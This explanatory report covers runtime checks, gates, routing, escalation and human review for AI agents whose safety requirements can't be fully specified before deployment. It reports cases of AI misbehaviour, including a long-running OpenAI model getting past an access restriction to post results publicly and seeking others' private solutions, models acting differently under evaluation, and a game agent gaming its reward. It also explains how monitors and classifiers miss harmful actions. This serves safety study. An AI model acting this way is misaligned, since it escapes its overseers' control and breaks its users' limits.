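# Runtime routing, escalation and human review for AI safety requirements that cannot be specified before deployment

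## Checking an AI system before and during use

Before an AI system is released, the people who build or run it can test it, prove things about its code, or remove abilities it does not need. During use, they can place automatic checks between the system and the outside world, and send doubtful cases to another model or a person. Software engineers checked programs both before and during use long before modern AI, and the term "runtime verification", for checking a program as it runs, goes back to a workshop in 2001. AI systems are harder to check because people want things from them that nobody can state exactly in advance. For example, an owner who gives a system access to the firm's email and bank account wants it to stay within a daily spending limit, which a program can enforce, but also to do nothing the owner would object to, which no program can enforce as stated.

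Checking AI systems before and during use has become more pressing with AI agents, which take actions such as moving money or editing files instead of only producing text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, separates research by whether it belongs before or after release. Before release, developers define what the system is for and assess whether it works as specified. Research for after release covers monitoring and intervention, which the report calls control. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, four of which concern systems already in operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

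### An assistant that sends email and pays invoices

The owner of a small print shop might give an AI assistant access to the shop's email and payment account so that it can answer customers, chase late payers and pay suppliers. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* is one product of roughly this kind. It connects Claude models to QuickBooks, PayPal, Google Workspace and other programs that small firms already use. Owners "approve before anything sends, posts, or pays", although they can let a task run from end to end when they feel ready. The card network Visa is testing a system with less supervision. Smith reports in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* that Visa's pilot with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust lets agents start and complete invoice payments without human authentication, based on clear directions about what to pay and how.

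A *safety requirement* is anything a system must or must not do to avoid harm, whether or not anyone has written it down. One definition from NIST, the US standards institute, is similarly broad and covers any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". The print shop's assistant has six:

- **R1.** The assistant pays no recipient more than a set total in one day.
- **R2.** Once the owner withdraws access, the assistant sends nothing more.
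- **R3.** The assistant sends no personal data to recipients whom the owner has not approved.
- **R4.** A confirmation eventually follows every payment.
- **R5.** The assistant treats comparable customers alike.
- **R6.** The assistant does nothing that the owner would object to in a situation nobody foresaw.

R1 to R4 are adapted from Ray (2026), *What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 preprint about the limits of automatic checks on agents. In the preprint, R1 to R3 are rules for an email and payments assistant much like this one, and R4 comes from one of the proofs. R5 and R6 are not in the preprint.

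Suppose two regular customers are both thirty days late in paying, and the assistant sends one a friendly reminder and the other a threat of debt collection, for no reason that the owner could give. That breaks R5, even though each email might look acceptable on its own. For R6, suppose a customer has died and the assistant sends the family a third reminder about an unpaid order of business cards. The email meets R1 to R5, but the owner would have stopped it at once. From this, the owner learns of an *emergent requirement*, a safety requirement that nobody could state exactly before deployment and that becomes clear only in use.

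### From a requirement to a specification

A *specification* states a requirement exactly enough that a program or a trained checker can apply it. NIST's glossary defines the term more strictly, as a document that is complete, precise and verifiable.

R1 becomes a specification once the owner picks a number. In Ray's notation the test for each new payment is

spent + v ≤ c

where *c* is the daily limit, *spent* is what the recipient has already had that day, and *v* is the new payment. With a limit of $5,000 and $3,200 already paid, a further $1,500 passes, since the total comes to $4,700. A further $2,400 fails, since the total would be $5,600. Even this rule hides some decisions. The program needs a clock it can trust to tell it when one day ends and the next begins, and the owner has to settle whether a supplier with two bank accounts is one recipient or two.

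R3 is less precise. The list of approved recipients is exact, but whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so Ray leaves that decision to a *judge*, a model that reads the message and scores it. Because judges make mistakes, R3 has a specification only in the looser sense that a trained checker can apply it but isn't guaranteed to be right.

R4 sets no deadline, so a missing confirmation might always still arrive. R4 is therefore not a "safety property" in the formal sense, which is a requirement whose every violation shows up at some definite point in a finite record of what the system did. R5 would need somebody to say which customers are comparable and in what respects. R6 has no wording beyond the owner's likely reaction.

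### Pre-deployment checks

A *pre-deployment check* is a proof, test or design restriction that people complete before they release the system. The developer of the print shop's assistant could use any of the three. They could prove that the payment code never lets a day's total for one recipient exceed the limit. They could test the assistant on five hundred invented invoices, some of them fraudulent, and count the ones it pays. They could also restrict the design by giving the assistant a bank login that can pay only a fixed list of suppliers.

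Testing and the restricted bank login give different kinds of assurance. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and it relies on the system behaving the same way at work. That is now less certain. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to a press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The restricted login does not depend on the model's behaviour, provided the bank enforces it. But it is blunt, and the owner will have to change it every time the shop takes on a new supplier.

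### Runtime checks and gates

A *runtime check* is an automatic check that runs while the system is working, usually before an action takes effect. It can be as small as the short Python programs in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools. These programs look at the details of a proposed action and the current contents of a database. The check for R2 could be a similar program, since it only looks up whether the owner has withdrawn access, which is one stored fact. The check for R3 needs a judge to read the email.

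The *gate* acts on the result of a check by allowing, blocking or changing the proposed action. In Ray's definition, its inputs are the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the scores from any judges. It also has to run before the action takes effect, because an email can't be unsent and money paid to a stranger is slow to recover, if it can be recovered at all. Changing an action is often the least disruptive choice. For example, if a message to a courier includes a customer's date of birth, the gate can delete that line and let the rest through.

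Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in daily use. Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask for permission before each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and dangerous, makes most of those decisions instead. Every action must pass the classifier except those that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's own project, which the user can inspect and undo later. When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block.

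From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start in auto mode, which uses this arrangement, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An update in October extended the default to most of the company's Claude apps on those plans.

### False alarms and misses

A check can be wrong by blocking or flagging a harmless case (a *false alarm*) or by letting a harmful case through (a *miss*). The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless cases, and the miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful cases.

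Suppose that over several months the print shop's assistant proposes 1,000 good payments and 10 bad ones. A check with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% will flag 50 of the good payments and 8 of the bad ones, and will miss the other 2 bad ones. Only 8 of the 58 flagged payments are bad, and a person or another system has to separate them from the 50 good ones.

When a judge gives scores, the gate flags every action whose score reaches some threshold. If the owner lowers the threshold, the check misses fewer harmful actions but flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better judge, or more information for the judge, can reduce both errors.

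Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier in a working product. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them at more length. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two together. However, on a separate set of real actions in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. That set has only 52 actions, so a single case moves the rate by about two percentage points, and 17% is a rough estimate.

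In most of those misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated that as consent to overwrite the project's history. The print shop has the same problem whenever the owner writes "sort out the paper bill" and the assistant reads it as permission to do more than the owner meant.

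### Where a flagged payment can go

A gate that blocks every flagged action and does nothing else would leave the shop with 50 unpaid suppliers. The three fallbacks are routing, escalation and human review. A fallback's *trigger* is the condition that sends a case to it.

The trigger here is an unusual invoice. A paper supplier that has billed the shop about $1,200 a month for two years sends a bill for $4,100. The bill is under the daily limit, so R1 doesn't block it. BILL, for example, now offers customers a check that compares each invoice with the vendor's billing history and flags deviations before the customer schedules the payment. A check like this flags the $4,100 bill, and the gate holds the payment. The bill might be a typing error or a fraud, or it might be correct because the owner ordered extra paper for Christmas catalogues.

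**Routing** means automatically sending a case to a different model or procedure from the usual one. The flagged invoice goes to a slower, more capable model, along with the supplier's history and the last month's email. If that model finds an email from the owner asking for three times the usual amount of paper, it clears the invoice and the gate releases the payment within seconds. If the owner ordered by telephone, the second model has no more evidence of the order than the first had. Anthropic's two-stage classifier is also routing, since a flagged action moves from a quick procedure to a careful one, even though the same model runs both.

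**Escalation** means pausing a case and passing the decision to someone or something with more authority or information. It works only if the system has a *safe holding state*, a condition in which it can wait for a decision without causing harm. The assistant leaves the $4,100 bill unpaid, tells the owner that it is more than three times the usual amount, and asks whether to pay, refuse or wait. The owner remembers the telephone call and answers in a minute. An invoice due in two weeks can safely wait for that answer, but one due tonight from a supplier who stops deliveries over late payment cannot wait long. Claude Code escalates to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and if it is running in a mode with no way to ask anyone, it shuts down.

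In **human review**, a person examines a case, before or after the action takes effect, and has the power to change the outcome. Someone who can only read a log of past payments is not doing human review. For the $4,100 payment, the shop's bookkeeper opens the invoice, compares it with the delivery note, calls the supplier on the number in the shop's own records, and then approves or cancels the payment. She could make the same checks a week after the money had gone, but then she would have to ask for a refund.

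Under that definition, an approval counts as human review only if a person examines what is being approved. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has an agent that assembles payments into batches. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that in its first five weeks in production the agent ran 14 batches with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, and that a human or a separate system had to approve the release before any money moved. The batches averaged about 170 payments. A person who opens the doubtful ones is reviewing them, but no human review takes place if the person authorises the whole batch by pressing one button or if a separate system gives the approval.

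In practice, one fallback can lead to another. The second model may have low confidence in its result for the paper bill and pass the bill to the owner, who asks the bookkeeper to look into it, so one invoice goes through all three fallbacks in an afternoon. The fallbacks can also occur separately. The owner can answer an escalated question from a phone without opening the invoice, and the bookkeeper can spend Friday checking a sample of paid bills that no check flagged.

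The print shop, like anyone else who uses such a system, needs to know which requirements people can settle in advance and how well routing, escalation and human review handle the rest.

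## Why some safety requirements cannot be written before deployment

The owner of the print shop can write R1, the daily payment limit, in a minute, but could never write out R6 in full, which requires the assistant to do nothing the owner would object to in a situation nobody foresaw.

A safety requirement is emergent if nobody could specify it before release with the information they had, and something that happens during use then supplies the missing information. People often know what they want in general terms long before that. Any shop owner would say on the first day that the assistant must not delete files the shop still needs, but they can't say which files those will be.

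### Five causes

Sometimes the fact that decides whether an action is safe exists only at run time. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to free up space on the shop's shared drive, and it proposes to delete a folder of old artwork. The deletion is harmless if the owner has agreed to lose the folder, but neither the folder nor the agreement existed when the developer released the assistant. The developer can write "delete only with consent" in advance, but a program can apply that rule only if somebody has recorded the consent where the program can look it up, as with the withdrawal of access in R2. People more often give consent in a loosely worded sentence, such as the "clean up the PR" that misled Claude Code's classifier.

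Other requirements need open-ended judgement. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, takes five requirements for a company's purchasing agent and rates how well a rule could enforce each one at run time. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" rates high, because a program can look up the vendor before the order goes out. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers stay fair, explainable and open to challenge rates low, because somebody has to interpret it. The ratings are Koch's untested judgement. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, looks at a similar requirement, that a system handle all requests fairly, and finds that nobody could observe whether the system had met it. He offers first come, first served as a version people can check, but this is a different requirement, because serving requests in order can be unfair. For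 example, a print shop that followed it strictly would finish a nightclub's flyers before the programmes for tomorrow's funeral if the flyers were ordered first. Chopra warns that engineers who choose a meaning for a vague requirement are making a business decision that belongs to the customer.

Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a caller asks the assistant on Monday what paper a regular customer uses for its brochures, on Wednesday how many copies it has ordered, and on Friday when they will be ready. Each answer is ordinary, but a competitor could combine them to work out when the customer plans to launch a product. A rule can cover a sequence if its author knows what to look for, as R1 does by adding up the day's payments, but usually nobody knows. With 20 kinds of action, there are 3.2 million possible five-step sequences, and the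 same sequence can be fine for one customer and harmful for another.

In other cases, nobody foresaw the situation. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the designers did not anticipate that the system could score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

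Finally, norms or capabilities can change after release. Suppose fraudsters begin sending local firms forged notices of new bank details, and suppliers come to expect a telephone call before anyone acts on such a notice. Updating bank details from an email alone was acceptable before but is now careless, although the assistant's code is the same. Even if the shop's expectations stay the same, the developer may switch to a more capable model that can do things nobody had needed to forbid before.

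### A long-running model at OpenAI

One OpenAI model combined new capability with harm spread over many steps. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company gave a limited group of employees access, monitored what the model did, and saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

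In one case, the model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions. The model got past a restriction on outside access and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI uses this case to illustrate how each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

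OpenAI paused internal access. Many controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, so the company added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. This runtime check can escalate by pausing the session and alerting the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and gave users a better view of long sessions. Its models had been worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, so it trained the new model to improve this.

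To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no counts and rated the severity itself. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by the date of the post it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

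OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". One case can't establish this, though it may well be true. Some of what went wrong was easy to specify in advance. The instructions already specified where the results should go, and anyone could have written a rule against getting round restrictions. But OpenAI learned from use that this model would keep trying where earlier ones had stopped, and that checks on single actions were not enough to contain it.

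### Cannot, not yet and too costly

When a requirement has no specification, it is worth asking what more time and money before release would have bought.

Sometimes a requirement just has not been specified *yet*, and a single conversation would have been enough to do it. Chopra quotes a requirement that users "should not have to wait unduly long to get a license". Nobody can check that until the customer picks a number, as in "no more than five days". Another of his examples requires goods to be ordered within two days in 60% of cases. It does not specify the period over which to calculate the percentage, and adding "each month" fixes this.

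Other specifications are possible but take too much work. The owner of the print shop could mark every folder on the shared drive "keep" or "delete", which would settle the question of consent for the existing folders but take several days. Translating an agreed requirement into a formal language also takes effort, and language models do not yet do it reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which models translated plain English into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. An expert would have to check each one, although better models may reduce that work.

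A safety requirement *cannot* be specified before deployment when it depends on information that does not exist yet. The developer could not have learned before release, however much it spent, whether the owner would consent to losing a folder that had not been created.

Unforeseen situations are harder to classify. If someone had asked the owner in advance whether the assistant should chase a dead customer for payment, the owner would have said no at once, so that rule looks like one that could have been written before deployment. But the owner can't think of every such question or tell when the list is complete. R6 as a whole therefore can't be specified in advance, even though each rule added from experience looks obvious afterwards.

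### The incomplete-contract argument

Economists and lawyers have studied for decades why contracts can't cover everything, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply that work to AI. They start from an ideal, the *complete contingent contract*, which fixes what an agent will receive for every action in every state of the world. This contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the goals of the person who hired them.

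The second premise is that people routinely can't write such contracts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

The third premise is that AI designers face much the same limits. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, designers write a *reward function* that gives a value to each action in each state, as a contract does for a human agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third applies the question about time and money.

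| Why contracts have gaps | The parallel in AI design | What more effort before release would do |
|---|---|---|
| People can't think of every circumstance | Side effects that nobody considered | Reduce the surprises without ending them |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Close the gap, at a price |
| The enforcer can't observe or verify something, or nobody can describe it clearly | No known method can learn it | Nothing, until a better method or the missing fact arrives |
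| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward | Little, since they are waiting for information |
| The parties leave the gap to a court | Designers leave the gap to a third party | Little, for the same reason |

They also list strategic behaviour, such as one party hiding what it knows, but say this carries over less obviously. They conclude from the parallels that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

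Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system can work towards something other than what people want, even if it has no interests of its own as an employee does. Its designers give it only their *stated* goal, which may differ from what people want. Specifying only the parts that are easy to measure can make matters worse. They cite a school that pays teachers by test scores and gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that nobody measures. Similarly, a print shop that scored its assistant on invoices collected might get more reminders sent to grieving families.

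The fourth premise explains why contracts with gaps still work between people. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad about it. Law and custom have added an unwritten term to her contract. The last premise is that a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no access to such terms, so it knocks the vase over.

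Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to read a community's norms and predict what it would condemn. They don't think building in a fixed set of norms would solve the problem, because writing those norms down would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For a robot carrying boxes past a vase, the right action changes if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and perhaps changes again if the patients regard the vase as sacred.

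The argument relies on analogy rather than experiment. Its last premise is also weaker now than in 2018, because language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and their output usually reflects that people dislike broken vases. That is not always enough, since a system can correctly flag a danger and still be wrong about whether the user agreed to it. In hard cases, the human worker can also ask, or eventually go to a lawyer or a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need similar institutions.

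### Software that handles its requirements while running

Software engineers have faced a version of this problem in systems that adapt to changing surroundings, such as smart homes. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues) describes an office system that keeps the same list of contacts on all of a worker's devices. The requirement that the devices match "at all times" cannot be met when the network fails. An engineer could add a clause for each kind of failure, but the system could still do only what someone had listed.

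RELAX is a language for writing requirements that lets engineers loosen some of them. The engineer decides which requirements must always hold and leaves those unchanged. Whittle and colleagues give safety as the example. The engineer can loosen the others with phrases such as "as many as possible" or "as early as possible", and record what the system should monitor. In their main example, a smart home, the fridge reads as many food packages as possible instead of all of them, so that the home can divert resources in an emergency. The system meets a loosened requirement to some degree between 0 and 1. For "as early as possible", the degree is highest with no delay and falls as the delay grows, but never reaches zero.

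Chopra objects that if no delay ever counts as a failure, nobody can show that the system has violated the requirement. Whittle and colleagues loosen even the requirement for Mary's minimum liquid intake, which they call "life-critical", and ask only that her home get close to the minimum and reach it "eventually". Like the payment confirmation in R4, this requirement has no deadline, so a monitor could never report that Mary had gone too long without water.

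In *Requirements reflection*, Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues (2010) proposed making requirements available to a program while it runs, just as some programs can already inspect and change their own structure. Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues develop the idea in *Requirements-Aware Systems*, which presents a research agenda rather than a working system. The system they propose would keep in memory its goals, the assumptions behind them and other ways of meeting them, and would look for a better option when an assumption failed. For example, if a web service became too slow, the system could consider a faster one, taking into account its cost and security. They acknowledge that an unexpected situation may create entirely new requirements, and say that no technique they knew of could handle so much change and uncertainty.

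Chopra rejects the whole approach, because "a system cannot adapt to a contingency it was not built to handle". He would have engineers prepare several designs in advance, each for a different set of assumptions about the system's surroundings, and let a controller switch to whichever design fits. If none fits, the controller keeps using the current one. In the print shop, it would send the third reminder to the dead customer's family. Chopra was writing in 2012, and language models can now respond sensibly to many situations that nobody prepared them for, but they still can't supply a fact that only the owner knows. When no prepared case fits, it is usually safer to pause and pass the case on, although the system then needs a trigger that detects when nothing fits.

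### Allowing a few actions and forbidding the rest

A strong objection to this argument is that people don't have to specify every harm if they can specify a small set of allowed actions and forbid everything else. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for such limits. Safety training uses a finite set of examples, such as the 161,000 comparisons in one well-known dataset, and no such set can cover all the ways millions of people use the finished systems. A list of permitted tools, by contrast, applies equally in unfamiliar situations. For instance, the print shop's restricted bank login can't be used to pay a stranger, however clever the fraud is, and nobody has to anticipate the fraud for the restriction to work.

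The objection is right for harms like that one, and developers should restrict what a system can do wherever possible. Koch similarly argues that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if a purchasing agent has only purchasing tools and limited logins. But the restriction has to hold, and OpenAI's long-running model got past one.

Short lists of allowed actions also make a system less useful. An assistant that can only read invoices will do very little harm, but it can't pay them. Dantas and colleagues account for both safety and usefulness by measuring the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and safely. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only indirect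 evidence about lists of allowed actions, since the check blocked unsafe actions individually, and Dantas and colleagues say the study needs independent replication. Still, it suggests that blocking most unsafe actions may leave very few tasks completed correctly and safely.

The harder problem is that many allowed actions are harmful only in some contexts. Any useful list for the print shop will include emailing customers about unpaid invoices and answering questions about orders. But a reminder could go to a customer who has died, and a competitor could combine three harmless answers to learn something confidential. The owner could allow reminders only to customers who are alive, aren't disputing the bill and haven't already paid by cheque. But each condition covers a case that somebody thought of, so the list, like a contract, would still miss the cases nobody foresaw.

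Ng and colleagues don't rely on the list alone either. Their rule is to deny unknown actions by default and escalate them. Koch's purchasing agent needs a person's approval for anything above €5,000, a rule that a program can apply exactly. The rule picks out the purchases that a person has to look at without defining a bad purchase.

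## What can be settled before deployment

The print shop's owner and the assistant's developer can do a good deal about R1 to R6 before deployment with design restrictions, proofs and tests. A restriction depends on the component that enforces it, a proof on its assumptions, and a test on later use resembling the test.

### Restrictions by design

The restricted bank login and a daily limit that the bank enforces both hold no matter what the assistant does. So does isolation, which means running a system where it can reach only what it needs.

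In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define an agent's *operational envelope* as the space within which a company has certified it to work. The first part of that envelope is the list of permitted actions. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It can flag suspicious transactions, file legally required reports and escalate cases, but it can't approve loans or carry out trades. They also warn that controls inside an application can fail when somebody misconfigures it, which is a reason to set the print shop's limit at the bank and not in the assistant's settings.

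A restriction also has to cover every route to the same result. A capped bank login does little good if the assistant can email the bookkeeper, who has no cap and is used to paying what it requests. More capable models are more likely to find a route the designer overlooked, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

Sometimes a blunt restriction can replace a judgement that nobody can specify. For example, if the mail server refuses all messages to unapproved recipients, R3 holds without a judge to look for personal data, but the assistant can't answer a new customer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls such conditions "conservative" because they are enough for safety but also rule out some harmless behaviour. The easier targets it lists include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited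 time.

### Proofs about networks and about ordinary software

A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including the ones nobody thought to test. One method for neural networks starts with a range for each input and calculates the range that each later value can take. For example, if one unit computes 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating this through every layer gives limits on the final output that hold for all inputs in the starting ranges.

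However, the limits get looser along the way. If x and y are always equal, the true output is x, which lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range is three times too wide. In a large network, thousands of such steps can make the final limits useless. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees in the comments on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

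Most proofs about networks concern robustness, meaning that a small change to the input, such as a few altered pixels, doesn't change the answer. Tuan and Sanyal point out that this differs from proving that an agent never approves a loan above an applicant's debt limit, which depends on a series of steps.

Ordinary software is easier to verify. Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system core with a complete formal proof, and HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that showed formal methods could eliminate exploitable bugs. Both took a great deal of skilled labour, but a design restriction such as a spending limit needs this kind of proof, because the component that enforces it is ordinary software. The developer can prove that the payment code never exceeds the limit without proving anything about the model that uses it. The proof would still depend on the hardware working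 as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical hardware weaknesses.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from software to its effects on the world. Their approach has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

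Suppose an AI system controls the print shop's drying oven. The world model contains two assumptions: the oven never heats up by more than 2°C a minute, and it starts to cool as soon as the power goes off. The specification requires that the temperature never exceed 50°C. A small program reads the temperature every minute and, if it is 47°C or above, keeps the power off until the next reading. The oven can't reach 49°C within a minute of a reading below 47°C, and it only cools after a reading of 47°C or above. So an oven that starts cold never reaches 50°C, however the AI system controls it between readings.

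This world model only sets an upper limit on how fast the temperature can rise, rather than predicting the temperature. The limit can be higher than the true maximum rate without invalidating the proof. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation* because everything it implies is true, even though it leaves a lot out.

The case for the programme starts with the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. Under the programme, an AI system can propose an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. A *gatekeeper*, a simple program between the system and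 the world, then checks the proof, so nobody needs to understand the system's inner workings. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof, even if finding it was extremely hard.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

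(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, that comes to about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last argument is weaker, because a system may predict people well without giving anyone a model that experts can read and check. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

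"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give. A hand-written rule for a limited requirement, like R1, is at level 3. A plain-English rule interpreted by an opaque AI model is at level 2, and R3's judge works roughly this way. Level 7 covers everything people might want in every context, and R6 requires something close to that for one owner.

### Objections and replies

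Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the parts. A proof applies only to the model, so if somebody blocks the oven's vent and the temperature starts rising by 5°C a minute, the oven overheats even though the proof is still valid. An engineer can probably list most of the ways an oven can go wrong. But critics argue that for engineered viruses or mass deception, the model would have to include human bodies or minds, along with measurements of their starting condition that nobody can take. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology alone would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

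Critics also doubt that AI will help with the modelling soon enough to matter. Even with a proof, a laboratory would need a way to check that its DNA machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden defects.

Some replies narrow the claim. Martinez Suñe says the approach requires only a failure rate that developers can quantify, not a rate of zero. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods are still useful. In one arrangement, the verifier has to show only that the system will stay, for the next two steps, in states from which a simple backup controller can recover. If it can't show that, the backup takes over. A monitor also compares incoming data with the world model, so the blocked vent would show up as an unexpectedly fast rise.

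Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on this reply, calls the programme "vaporware" and says that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. The remark about monitoring goes too far, since a guarantee that depends on a world model is worth more if something keeps checking the model. But the need for checking does mean that the developer's proof before deployment is conditional on the world model, and that part of the assurance comes only at run time.

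Replying about DNA, Ammann suggests comparing each protein that a virus codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and blocking any sequence that could help a virus enter those cells. This would also block some gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro instead suggests that a biosafety board draw up a list of allowed sequences and that the machine make nothing else. This design restriction is much simpler and far more practical, but it relies on people to decide what is harmful and does not prove harmlessness from biology.

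Ammann also concedes that the approach suits well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what individual people do. Chatbots are a poor fit because language is too open for safety to be formally specified. R5 and R6 involve both language and individual people.

Work since then hasn't settled the argument. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme in this area since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that AI progressed faster than expected and that ARIA has moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for modelling and proof. In the original plan, ARIA also hoped for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but Ammann now judges timely international agreement less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.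 For harder cases, such as a neural network that controls a power grid, the plan relies on *neural certificates*. These are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and a valid one implies that the network has the desired property. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

Researchers disagree about how far learned world models can help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which the error of a learned model could be measured, and proposes systems that refine and verify their models as they operate. The proposal is a research vision based on separate results. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation or memory can lead to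 unsafe decisions. In their survey of language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues found no method that is sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the original requirement and keeping the agent useful. They give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty, so newer studies could change these conclusions. For now, proof works best on the software around a model and on physical systems that engineers already understand well.

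### What a clean test shows

When nobody can prove that a system meets a requirement, the developer can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

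For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Having 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n means that, if the rate were higher, a run of n tests with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the run raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

If the print shop's assistant handles 500 invented invoices without a mistake, its failure rate could still be 0.6%. Only the fraudulent invoices count towards the miss rate. If there were 20 of them and the assistant refused them all, it could still miss about 14% of frauds.

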